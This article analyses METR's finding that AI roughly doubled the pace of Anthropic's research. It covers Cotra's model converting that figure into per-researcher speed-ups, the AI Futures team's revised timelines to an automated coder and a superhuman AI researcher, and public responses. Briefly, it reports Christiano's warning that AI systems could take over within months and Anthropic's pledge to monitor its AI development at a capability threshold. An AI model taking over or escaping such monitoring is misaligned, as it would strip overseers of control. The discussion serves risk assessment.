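Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress requires AI to speed up individual researchers by far more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power as well as through better methods. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let *m* be the overall acceleration and *s* the share of normal progress that comes from methods. Methods then have to advance faster by a factor of:

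$$k=1+\frac{m-1}{s}$$

For a doubling, *k* is 3 if methods normally supply half of the progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range. New methods require experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow by *k*². Allowing for more uncertainty, Cotra takes *k* to be 2 to 3, which gives a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to perhaps 10, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

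Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times faster. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

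Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers had earlier estimated a median gain of 2 times from Opus 4.6 and an average gain of 4 times from Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted this and thought the true increase was nearer 1.6 times.

Cotra's result also depends heavily on its starting point. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If AI is the only cause and *s* is between a half and two-thirds, the same formula converts those values into researchers working about 2 to 25 times as fast, before allowing for harder discoveries, so self-reports of 4, 8 or 20 would all have seemed to agree with the model.

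### How forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures team estimates that METR's figures imply that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to attribute 80% of the doubling to AI, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

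Each of the team's milestones is harder than the last. A leading company has an *automated coder* when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for code. It has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
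| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All: some time in 2027 |

Eli Lifland's expectations changed the most. In August he expected the easier milestone in 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070, and by November he expected the harder one within about a year. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

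The team calculated the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median fell to February 2027. Most of these methods start from data on Anthropic's own performance or staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. The team wrote quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't determine why its model had gone wrong.

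METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove earlier forecasts wrong. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3. A Brier score requires a definite yes-or-no outcome, but whether AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times is a matter of judgement, and most of the evidence is secret.

thezvi objects to the timing of the revisions. Anthropic's own documents had given estimates of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier and later 1.7, and company insiders had been saying publicly that things were moving fast. Someone who already believed them had little reason to change her dates by years when METR reported 2. The objection has a basis in theory, because a forecaster who can guess which way her next revision will go should make it now. Kokotajlo's median moved two years earlier between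 the start of 2026 and August, then earlier again. But a run of shocks in one direction can also happen to a careful forecaster, and an outside check on a company's claims is worth more than another claim from inside it.

Some expectations shifted less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam's article, also from November, cites real-world data from OpenAI as a reason to expect slower progress. The two camps disagree about whether work on well-specified problems is enough to automate research. If it isn't, METR's doubling and Naam's slower trend can both be right.

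### What the forecasters did next

The clearest response to the new forecasts was public argument. Within five days of METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks and a long interview. He warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

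The new dates alone probably don't explain these appeals. By August, when the AI Futures team still thought AI was progressing more slowly than in its scenario, it had already published a plan for managing AI up to 2040 and a proposal for pacing American companies. The revision made the team's appeals more urgent but didn't reverse its position, and a person who already campaigns for slower development has few larger steps to take in public.

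There seems to be no public record of any of these forecasters changing jobs, investments or family plans because of the November revision. That is weak evidence that nothing changed, since people rarely announce such decisions and only days or weeks had passed. Christiano is the most interesting case because he could act on his expectations by proposing to OpenAI's board that it stop a training run. However, boards seldom publish what their members propose, and Mother Jones notes that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

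Anthropic tied its conduct in advance to an estimate of how much AI speeds up progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development. In August it said it hadn't reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it. McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stands, along with new security measures.

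On 12 September, a month into METR's 11-week visit, Amodei publicly urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. METR's estimate can't show whether his own company, Anthropic, did so, because it averages the twelve months to October 2026, and only the last few weeks came after his appeal. Repeating the measurement in a year would show whether Anthropic slowed down, if the company lets METR return and publishes enough of the result.
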